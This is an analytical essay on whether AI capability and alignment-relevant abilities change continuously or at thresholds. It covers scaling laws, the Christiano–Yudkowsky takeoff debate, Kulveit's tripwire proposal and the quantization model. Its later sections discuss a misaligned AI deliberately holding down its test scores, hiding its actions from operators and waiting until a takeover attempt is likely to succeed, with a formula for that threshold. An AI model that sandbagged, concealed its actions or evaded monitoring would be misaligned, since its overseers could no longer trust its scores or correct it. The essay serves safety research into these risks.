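# Continuous and Discrete Models of AI Capability and Alignment

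## What continuous and discontinuous mean for a learning system

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect the abilities that matter most, such as general reasoning and skilled deception, to arrive at a threshold, so that a system either has them or lacks them. Others expect these abilities to develop gradually, with many systems deceiving badly before any does it well. The disagreement matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, because it affects how much anyone can learn about powerful systems by studying weaker ones. Jan Kulveit argued in a 2022 essay, *Continuity Assumptions*, that this difference of intuition underlies many other disputes in AI safety.

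Both camps take the words "continuous" and "discontinuous" from mathematics and often use them loosely. The exact meanings are not difficult.

### Jumps, steep rises and speed limits

A quantity changes continuously along an axis if, from any point, a small enough step keeps the change in the quantity within any chosen tolerance, however tiny. The step function, which is 0 for every x below zero and 1 from zero onwards, is not continuous. Two points on opposite sides of zero differ in value by 1, however close they are. This is a discontinuity, or true jump, because the function takes no values between 0 and 1.

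A curve that climbs from 0.01 to 0.99 within a millionth of a unit looks identical to a step function on any ordinary graph. Enough magnification would show a steep ramp that passes through every value in between, so the change is still continuous. The difference can matter in practice, because someone who moves in small enough steps can stop partway up the ramp.

Continuity alone sets no limit on steepness. A stronger property, Lipschitz continuity, does. A function f has it if there is some fixed number K such that

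|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K × |a − b|

for every pair of points a and b. K works like a speed limit: a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour is at most 50 kilometres away after half an hour, whatever the driver did in between. The step function has no such K. Neither does the square root function, which is continuous but starts out infinitely steep at zero. I​f K is known, a step of size h can change the quantity by at most K × h. When people take comfort from the thought that AI progress is continuous, this is usually the assurance they need, with a K small enough to leave time to react. Plain continuity does not give it to them.

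### How a network learns

Older AI programs were often symbolic systems, which programmers built from explicit symbols and rules. A program that computes income tax either contains the rule for a certain exemption or does not. Adding the rule changes the program's behaviour at once in every case the rule covers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki contrasts software of this general kind, a collection of techniques aimed at specific capabilities, with modern AI, which mostly draws on the single, less interpretable process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. The predictor is a neural network, in effect a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes rules into it, and it can get the plural of a rare noun right 30% of the time and later 60%. But a network could also acquire a skill that works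 only once all its parts are in place, so the contrast with symbolic systems does not show that networks always improve gradually.

The procedure that adjusts the weights is gradient descent. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The essay *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* uses the text "The sky is" as its example. An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%. Calculus then shows, for each weight, which direction of change would make "blue" more likely and how strongly, and the algorithm moves every weight slightly in that direction:

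new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each step moves the weights, and training repeats these steps over an enormous quantity of text. In an ordinary network the output probabilities depend continuously on the weights, so a small enough step can change the probabilities only a little. Much of the intuition for gradual change comes from this fact. But it doesn't give us a useful K, because training takes a great many steps and nothing in the procedure prevents a large change in behaviour within a short stretch of them.

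Developers call this first stage pretraining. They usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

### Loss, scaling laws and abilities

Loss is the error that pretraining reduces. For a single token it is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the 0.001% for "blue" gives a loss of 11.5, a probability of 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The average loss per token on text the model did not train on is its log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. If those figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to a choice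 among about 2.7 and 2.5 tokens. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5, although this difference looks small.

A scaling law is a smooth curve that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power spent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the basic form as a floor plus a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the resource, L∞ is the floor that loss approaches but does not cross, A is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as C grows. If α is 0.1, doubling C removes about 7% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes 1,024 times the resource. Researchers fit the curve to many small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one before they train it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains this practice.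 The forecasts have often been good, but they rest on a fit to a limited range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading the law as a universal theorem.

Loss is a poor guide to performance on any particular task, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark registers progress only within a band of difficulty. Models that are too weak all score near the bottom, and strong ones soon reach the top. The benchmark is then "saturated" and, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes, someone writes a harder one whose scores are not on the same scale. Some of the S-shape in benchmark curves comes from scores having a floor and a ceiling.

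The seed of a training run determines its random starting weights and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, sometimes with different skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that scaling plots usually show a single run at each size. Using the same seed at every size does not make the sizes comparable, because one seed gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different sizes.

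An ability is emergent if smaller models perform at about chance, larger models perform well above chance, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the improvement. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps occur in the models' abilities or result from the scoring method.

### Four axes

Whether AI progress is continuous depends on what is being measured and along which axis. The debate involves four axes, and people easily switch between them.

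The first axis is training steps within one run. It is the only one of the four axes that the argument from gradient descent directly applies to, because each step changes the network only slightly.

Scale differs from training steps because comparisons across scale are usually between separate networks, such as one with one billion weights and one with two billion, each with its own training run. If loss falls smoothly with scale, that is an empirical finding and does not follow from the small steps of training. Whether a given skill also rises smoothly with scale is a further question.

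Progress measured against calendar time depends partly on budgets, release dates and the number of groups at work. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* measures progress this way and calls it discontinuous if it switches to a new mode of growth, which could appear as a jump in capability or in its rate of change. The second case would not count under the mathematical definition, because a curve can change slope suddenly and still be continuous. Epoch AI, a research group, may have found an example of such a change. On its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that method. A faster slope can make a forecast badly wrong even if capability never jumps.

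The last axis is change of architecture or method, where even a small step is hard to define because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two designs. Reasoning models are an example. They work through a problem in text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and reinforcement learning after pretraining makes them better at it. Kaplan (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of around 0.904. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, they score 127 and 142.5 respectively, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article by IT之家. On a plot of capability against pretraining loss, o1 would therefore be 15.5 points directly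 above GPT-4o.

That vertical gap shows that a variable missing from the plot changed, not that capability jumped. Capability might well climb smoothly if the horizontal axis were the amount of reinforcement learning. This is a common reason why a curve is smooth on one axis and abrupt on another. In a hypothetical example from a reader's comment on Kulveit's essay, an AI system begins to improve itself on a fixed stock of computers. Its power would rise vertically on a graph against computing power because the graph leaves out time.

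How abrupt progress looks also depends on the choice of axis. Kulveit suggests that the leap in computer Go made by AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much less pronounced when plotted against something like learning effort instead of date. Combining components also smooths progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that each component of a technology may go from useless to useful quite suddenly while the technology as a whole improves steadily, because the components arrive at different times.

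### The same curve, sampled twice

Suppose an ability follows the logistic curve, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is some measure of scale and f(x) is the share of tasks a model completes. Suppose developers build a model at every whole-number value of x from −4 to 4.

| x | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

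The climb is gradual, with no model beating its predecessor by more than about 23 percentage points. The gain could never exceed 25 points, because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, which is its K.

Now suppose that developers build only the models at −4 and 4. The first completes 2% of tasks and the second 98%. The function is the same, but the ability now looks like a switch. Over this gap, the speed limit allows a change of 8 × 1/4 = 2, which rules nothing out because a score can never change by more than 1. The two results also fit a step function that jumps at any point between the models. Only results from models in the gap could distinguish the two, and even those would just narrow the interval in which a jump could occur. A finite set of measurements cannot establish or exclude a true jump without some independent reason to believe that the rate is bounded.

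The rise from 2% to 98% would be hard to forecast even with an earlier model at x = −12, which would complete about 0.0006% of tasks. A straight line through 0.0006% and 2% predicts around 4% for the model at x = 4. Plotting the logarithm of the odds of success gives −12 and −4, and extending that line to 4 correctly predicts 98%. But that forecast requires the correct guess about the shape of the curve and a test with hundreds of thousands of questions, since the earliest model succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts. It would almost certainly score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

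### The two pictures

Two kinds of safety work, interpretability and oversight, depend heavily on whether a learning system changes continuously or discontinuously. Interpretability is the study of what a network represents and computes internally. Oversight is how people, or other models, check what a model does and correct it.

According to the threshold view, important abilities and dangers appear suddenly at a boundary, and lessons learned below it may not hold above it. Someone who holds this view would expect few informative systems near the boundary, little warning from trends, and interpretability tools and oversight methods that work well on weak systems but fail on the first strong one. A steep but continuous rise would have much the same effect if it fell between two successive models or finished before anyone responded. A long series of models that deceive with partial competence,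 each slightly better than the last, would be evidence against the view.

On the gradual view, there are intermediate systems on every dimension that matters, and lessons from them apply to later systems. People who hold this view would expect to catch models attempting deception and doing it badly, to find rudimentary forms of the internal mechanisms behind a dangerous skill before the full skill appears, and to see oversight weaken gradually, while there is still time to slow development or repair the oversight. They need not expect a safe outcome, since a visible problem can still grow faster than people can fix it. The strongest evidence against their view would be a dangerous ability that is fully formed in one model, with no trace of it in a closely spaced earlier model.

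## Arguments for thresholds and arguments for gradual change

Both views are older than today's language models. People on each side argue largely from ideas about what intelligence is, how technologies develop and what a capable machine would choose to do. Some of these arguments are flawed, and others are sound but support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

### Is there a core of general intelligence?

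The threshold view has roots in symbolic AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system is a machine, such as a programmed computer, that stores structures built from symbols and can create, copy and alter them. If they were right, general intelligence requires a particular kind of machinery, and a system without it cannot compensate by having more of something else. But their claim still leaves much room for differences of degree. By "sufficient" they meant that someone could organise a large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent, although most symbol systems are not.

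Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related idea to argue against neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it exists because thoughts have parts and rules for combining them. A network could learn one of the two sentences without the other, so in their view a network would explain systematicity only if it implemented a symbol system. This argument can easily be extended to support a threshold, since a learner who acquires a rule acquires every case of it at once. But a learner can also start with a rough version of the rule that works only for short sentences and common words, and improve it over time. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens in a trained network.

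A more recent argument starts from the theory of computation. A system is Turing-complete if, with unlimited memory and time, it could carry out any computation that any computer can. A system either has this property or lacks it. Some proponents of a threshold reason from there as follows:

1. Human thought is universal in the same sense. People can model any mathematical object, at least with pen and paper to extend their memory, and can bundle its parts into new concepts.
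2. General intelligence is this modelling ability plus a planning procedure that can use any model the system forms, including models of situations it has never met.
3. Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing, so a planning procedure that depends on it is all-or-nothing too.
4. A system therefore either has general intelligence or does not, and one that has it works in a qualitatively different way from one that does not.

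If this is right, much current safety work won't carry over to generally intelligent systems. For example, if researchers learned to find and remove the part of a network that handles deception, a generally intelligent system could build a new part that does the same job indirectly. Proponents accept that a newly formed general component might control little of the system at first, so visible ability would lag behind the internal change. This doesn't reassure them, because researchers experimenting on such a system would mostly learn about the older components still producing its behavior.

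The third step is the weak one, because an ability can depend on an all-or-nothing property and still come in degrees. Driving ability, for example, comes in degrees even though driving requires an engine that runs. Very simple systems can also be Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, a row of cells that each update according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, if we ignore their finite memory, and adding general-purpose planning algorithms to them did not produce general intelligence. Those systems lacked speed, memory and good learned concepts, all of which come in degrees. Strictly speaking, no brain or computer is Turing-complete, because its memory is finite.

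A better model of a threshold is a geometric series. Suppose each idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas. One idea then produces, in total,

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

ideas, provided that r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. At r = 1 there is no finite total, because the average chain of ideas never dies out. So there is a real qualitative boundary here, although r itself can rise smoothly. There is also plenty of warning for anyone who knows what to plot, since 1 divided by the total is just 1 − r, a straight line that reaches zero at the boundary.

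The best-known version of the threshold view is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares predicted in 2022. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In a sharp left turn, a system's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Soares expects this because the same methods of reasoning work in many fields, so training on many tasks tends to teach them to a system. He argues that nothing comparable teaches a system its developers' aims, because a system with the wrong aims can predict and plan just as well. He cites humans as a precedent, since natural selection shaped their brains for survival and reproduction and they still invented contraception.

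This prediction claims both that capabilities and aims will diverge and that they will do so suddenly. They might instead diverge slowly, over many generations of models, which could be just as harmful. The human precedent is better evidence for divergence than for suddenness. It is an imperfect guide even to divergence, because AI developers can at least try to inspect their models' aims, while natural selection involved no such inspection.

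### Will a slightly worse AI come first?

The most influential argument for gradual change comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any recent growth in world output.

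His argument has three premises. First, a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Second, a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would have nearly as large an effect on growth and military power. Third, people will use the worse version because it is profitable. If some sum would buy an AI able to take over the world, half that sum would have bought an enormously profitable one six months earlier.

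MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in an online written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mostly granted the first premise and attacked the second. He argued that a precursor can contain 19 of the 20 crucial insights and have almost none of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains but do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used most of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

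Christiano had anticipated the argument that AI could leap ahead as humans did over chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, so that ability could change rapidly as a side effect. AI developers will aim directly at usefulness, and quantities that people deliberately optimise tend to improve more smoothly. If universality is valuable, developers will accept higher costs and slower systems to get it early, so it will first appear in a weak form.

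Yudkowsky called this last point very plausible but thought it irrelevant to how much time would follow. He also argued from the human case that some possible designs are a small change away from a brain selected for chimpanzee problems, yet can cope with nuclear physics. It seems hard to deny that such designs exist, but this does not mean developers will reach one in a single leap, and Christiano's point about deliberate optimisation is a reason to expect they will not. However, that point only supports a general tendency, and Yudkowsky was right that nobody had used it to derive a curve with specific years.

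Christiano also expected mediocre self-improvement to precede great self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces on average k neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, one neutron has on average about 0.00005 descendants if k is 0.999 and about 22,000 if k is 1.001.

This is the geometric series again, with k in place of r. After any fixed number of generations, the count depends continuously on k, and a true jump appears only in the limit of infinitely many generations. The history of the first reactor also supports the gradual view more than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the pile layer by layer, measured the neutrons as they went, and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. A small share of the neutrons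 emerged late, which slowed the growth enough for the team to control it. But the team knew from theory what to measure, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI that improves itself.

Christiano describes self-improvement as gradual but not slow. At some point, AI doubles the productivity of the whole research effort, humans and machines together. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into a single year. Christiano argues that before this happens, AI should overtake humans as a source of progress when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is thousands of times faster. However, he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, and then suddenly changed their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On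 AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky's more general complaint was that smoothness is too easy to find afterwards. Whatever happens, people will be able to identify earlier systems that foreshadowed the decisive one and draw a smooth curve through them, but if nobody chose that curve beforehand, it gave no warning. Kulveit replied in the comments on *Continuity Assumptions* that anyone can also find a jump in some quantity that nobody cares about. In his view, the dispute is about the dimensions that matter. That seems right, but it means that neither side has made a testable claim until it names the dimension in advance.

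Christiano and Yudkowsky found it very hard to turn their disagreement into bets. Their debate produced one clear bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), with his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

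Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit under Christiano's terms because he had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano had also written that losing might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The bet also couldn't settle much because each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours.

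### Systems in between

Christiano's argument is about economics and the order of inventions, while Kulveit's 2022 essay is about how gradual change would affect alignment. Kulveit lists the categories that people use for AI systems when they expect a threshold, and argues that continuity implies systems between those categories.

| | Before the threshold | In between | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
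| Generality | Cannot reason far from its training data | Reasons generally, within strict limits | Abilities carry over to distant fields |
| Strength | Harmless, but no help with alignment | Beats humans in some field, but plans a takeover badly | Could help with alignment, but deadly by default if misaligned |
| Deception | May have wrong aims, but cannot hide them competently | Deceives badly | Deceives too well for people to notice |

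Kulveit suspects that people who assume a sudden jump in one property of AI systems tend to assume jumps in other properties too, and end up dividing systems into just two kinds. The properties are logically separate, so each jump needs its own argument. For example, a sudden gain in generality would not by itself make a system skilled at lying.

If some AI systems are capable enough to be informative but too weak to be fatal, developers can test ideas on them and probably get more than one try at alignment. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successor, a strategy known as bootstrapping. And catching a model deceiving people would convince more people that the danger is real than an argument would.

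Kulveit illustrates this with tripwires. Developers train a large model with roughly current methods and, throughout training, test it on tasks that measure deception or a sudden betrayal. If change is continuous, the model does not go from very bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step, so the developers see the scores rise and can slow down or stop.

For this to work, the developers also need a speed limit, the K of Lipschitz continuity. Suppose s is the model's deception score, D is the score at which it becomes dangerous, and the score can rise by at most K per hour of training. If the developers test every h hours and need r hours to interpret a result and act on it, they can safely continue after a test only if

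s + K × (h + r) < D

With D at 0.8, K at 0.01, and h and r at five hours each, the developers must stop once the score reaches 0.7. If K is 0.1, the score could rise by a full point before anyone acted, so no score would be low enough to justify continuing. Nobody knows the value of K or D for deception. The formula also works only if s measures the deception that matters and the developers actually stop.

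Kulveit says explicitly that continuity does not make AI safe. People could align individual systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. Gradual change could also make some present-day lessons less useful, because politics and daily life would become strange well before the most powerful systems arrived. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff, by contrast, can assume it will happen in a world much like today's.

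### Steep change and the time to respond

Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of AI that learns the way brains do, tested Kulveit's argument with an extreme case in which somebody invents a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and trains a system with it. In the first 24 hours, the system goes from random weights to the level of a preschool child, and in the next 24 hours it reaches superintelligence. This change is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but Byrnes saw no practical difference between it and a jump.

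Kulveit answered that a method that learns so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the world would not look like today's. Kulveit also argued that the developers would still be choosing to continue training once the system passed roughly human level. With a fast enough oversight loop, they could notice and stop, and they might already have learned from a smaller AI accident to keep such a loop running.

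The second answer is correct but incomplete. With continuous change, hourly tests would give the developers 24 chances to stop during the second day, whereas a true jump would give them none. But the defence works only if the developers use one of those chances, which depends on institutions, habits and incentives.

Byrnes thought the two-day scenario was unrealistic. He expected researchers to assemble such an algorithm piece by piece, and to take perhaps a year or two to get from preschool level to superintelligence. He thought the extra time would help little, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit was more hopeful. He thought AI might become good at manipulating people before it reached general human ability, which could alarm people enough to stop development. He also thought large profits from narrower AI services might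 weaken the pressure to build something more general. Both views are guesses about politics, and knowing the shape of the capability curve would not show which is right.

Alexander argues in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Three years is ample time to run experiments on an intermediate system, but rather little to negotiate and enforce a treaty. The same curve can therefore be gradual for a laboratory and sudden for a government, so calling it "fast" is only meaningful if we specify who has to respond.

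### Which power comes first

The ordering objection would hold even if progress were slow. A comment on Kulveit's essay explains it using three points on a smooth path. At X, an AI becomes able to kill everyone unless people keep it under control. At Y, people working with AI become able to perform what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, which permanently removes the danger. At Z, people stop being able to understand what happens inside the AI. In the comment's interpretation, Yudkowsky claims that the order is Z, X, Y. People would then face an AI able to kill everyone before they could remove the danger, and without understanding what happens inside it.

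The smoothness of progress does not determine whether the power to do harm or the power to prevent it develops first. If two identical S-shaped curves represent these powers, shifting one along the horizontal axis can change which rises first, but both remain equally smooth. Pointing out that progress is continuous therefore does not answer the objection about ordering.

Test conditions also change sharply at X, even if capabilities approach it slowly, because a slightly better model can now kill everyone when the previous one could not. Developers cannot safely let a model attempt this in training, so they first see how a model behaves with this option when it could really carry it out.

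Kulveit would rather drop the idea of a pivotal act. No single AI can kill everyone at present, and Kulveit proposes to keep it that way by letting defences and the balance of power grow along with AI. If defences keep pace throughout, no AI will ever cross that threshold. An economy can grow enormously without anyone coming to own all of it, and Kulveit thinks power over human survival might work similarly.

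The reply in the same discussion is that this would be very difficult, because defences would have to hold against engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, and methods of attack nobody has thought of. Some defences may be harder to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. Defenders also have to obey laws and coordinate with each other, and they cannot fully trust their own AI systems. For example, few armies would give an AI complete access to the computers that control nuclear weapons, even to protect those computers.

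The overall risk depends on how many of the defences must hold. Suppose there are seven, each with an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all seven hold is only 48%. But if humanity can survive any one failure, as the critic thought likely for most of the list, and only two or more would be fatal, the chance of survival is 85%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities and the failures are unlikely to be independent. They show how two careful people can read the same list of threats and differ greatly in how alarmed they are.

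On balance, the ordering objection is the most serious of the three. Kulveit has described a path on which X never arrives. This refutes the claim that disaster follows from the structure of the problem, but it doesn't show that the path is likely.

### Abilities that a system hides

The tripwire example relies on a model's scores reflecting what it can do. Another comment on Kulveit's essay raises the possibility that a misaligned AI approaching human level might deliberately hold its scores there while its real abilities continue to grow. Even some animals pretend to be injured or dead when it benefits them.

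In the debate, Yudkowsky made the related point that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it does from its operators may well come before one that can conceal all of it. He expected the earlier AI to do nothing suspicious, because it would not want to get caught, whereas an AI confident of complete concealment would act.

Elementary decision theory shows how this works. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, B the value of success to the AI, and C the cost of getting caught. Attempting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

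p > C / (B + C)

If getting caught is 99 times as bad as success is good, the AI waits until its probability of success, p, exceeds 0.99. Even if its skill and p rise smoothly, its behaviour will switch abruptly from perfect cooperation to an attempt at takeover. Intermediate systems would exist, but observers would learn very little about the switch from them.

However, the formula applies only to a system that has stable aims that conflict with its developers', understands its situation, estimates p accurately and has the patience to wait. These abilities have to develop, and an earlier system with the same aims but poorer judgement would sometimes overestimate p, act too soon and get caught. Tripwires also do not depend on the AI choosing to attempt anything, because the developers assign the tasks. To defeat them, the AI must fail on purpose and do so convincingly, which is a form of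 deception that earlier versions should do badly. Researchers have caught real models in clumsy deceptions.

So concealment does not by itself defeat the gradual view, provided that testing begins while models are still bad at hiding things. But if developers respond to each failed deception by training the model until they no longer detect any, they may get a model that deceives more skilfully, and its test scores would look the same as if they had removed the deception. The gradual view implies that the clumsy stage will occur, but what developers learn from it depends on how they respond to the deception they catch.

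### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that humanity gets only one attempt at the real test. Several reviewers thought the conclusion depended on a discontinuity that the book does not defend.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Asterisk, Clara Collier called rapid self-improvement, or "FOOM", a key part of the book's story. She wrote that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have more than one shot. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He pointed out that in the book's own scenario, the AI cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He also argued that gradual progress would let people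 practice on less capable systems but would not give them extra tries at superintelligence. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth that astronomers have detected late. Earlier space missions taught engineers a lot that would help to deflect it, but the engineers would still get only one try, because failure is global and irreversible.

Clara Collier replied that FOOM had been the wrong word. She maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AI with general intelligence differs radically from the systems before it.

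Christiano draws a distinction that does much to resolve this. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a collection of reactions to the book, includes his complaint that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The first claim, which Harms defends with the asteroid example, does not require a discontinuity. Harms does not hold the second in its strong form either, since he expects the earlier work to be relevant but insufficient.

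"Insufficient" is then the claim that needs support, and AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves a gap here. He is sympathetic to the view that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But the claim in the book's title also requires either that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or that the differences won't matter. By then powerful AI may have been around for years, and researchers may have seen many models do harmful things nobody intended. Shlegeris thinks the book relies on the claim that none of this changes the outcome, and he found almost no argument for that claim in it.

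Anyone arguing for a threshold would need to rule out a process described by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which humans align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on upwards. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied believing that all will be well as long as AI progress stays on trend, and he wants to slow the period of fastest improvement.

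A system that improves gradually can still fail suddenly when one part fails. One commenter in the collection of reactions cites the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers had improved incrementally for years before it broke apart in 1986, after cold rubber seals failed to contain hot gas. Another contributor argues that an AI may have been scheming through many versions and reveal it only in the first version able to take over. In that case capability rises gradually, but past tests stop being a reliable guide to future behaviour. The book's argument doesn't require a jump in intelligence, but it does require a break of this kind, or some other reason why years of practice would fall short.

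### Where argument runs out

Reasoning alone settles a few points. Continuous progress can still lead to catastrophe, because it may be too fast or the dangerous ability may come first. Smooth progress can also include a first test whose result cannot be undone. Useful intelligence need not be all-or-nothing just because Turing-completeness is.

The rest cannot be deduced. Someone has to measure how much a dangerous skill can grow between two tests and compare that with how long people take to react. Whether defensive uses of AI arrive before destructive ones depends on the particular technologies. Researchers can check whether a method that works on one model still works on a more capable one, but only for one pair of existing models at a time. Kulveit doubts that individual findings will change many minds, because intuitions about continuity come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and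 science, and clever people can reinterpret almost any observation to fit them. It would help if each side named the measurement before seeing the result, as Christiano and Yudkowsky once did.

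## Mathematical models in which smooth loss and sudden skills coexist

The loss of language models falls smoothly with scale, while some of their skills seem to appear suddenly. People tend to cite the skills as evidence for thresholds and the loss as evidence for gradual change. Several mathematical theories each derive both patterns from a single set of assumptions. They give different explanations for why skills appear suddenly, and they model change along different axes.

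### Discrete skills under a smooth average

The simplest of these theories is the quantization model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. They call each skill a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in indivisible packets. The model has three main assumptions:

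1. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a larger network has the skills of a smaller one plus some more.
3. The usefulness of skills follows a power law. The k-th skill matters in a share p_k of all predictions, where

p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1)

Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

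Suppose also that each prediction depends on a single skill, and that the average loss on it is u without the skill and v with it. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = v + (u − v) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the area under the curve k^−(a+1) from n onwards is a good approximation to the sum of those terms, and that area is n^−a / a. So

L_n − v ≈ (u − v) / (a × ζ(a+1)) × n^−a

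The left side is the part of the loss above the floor v that learning more skills could still remove. It falls as a power of n, even though each skill is learned all at once.

If a = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, going from 100 skills to 1,000 divides the remaining loss by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The network acquires the skill ranked 500th during this increase.

| Skills learned | 100 | 499 | 500 | 1,000 |
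|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining loss, as a share of u − v | 7.7% | 3.43% | 3.42% | 2.4% |
| Skill ranked 500th | absent | absent | present | present |

That skill matters in about one prediction in 29,000, and learning it removes only 0.1% of the remaining loss. Nobody would notice the change in the average loss, but a test of that skill alone would go from failure to success.

Deriving a scaling law from this model requires linking the number of learned skills, n, to resources. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the remaining loss falls as size to the power −a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill once the training set contains a fixed number of examples that use it. The n-th skill appears in a share of examples proportional to n^−(a+1), so the number of learned skills grows only as D^(1/(a+1))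 for a data set of size D, and the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 0.5, ten times the weights would cut the remaining loss 3.2-fold, but ten times the data only 2.2-fold. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula, in which extra weights help only to the extent that there is enough distinct text to teach the additional skills.

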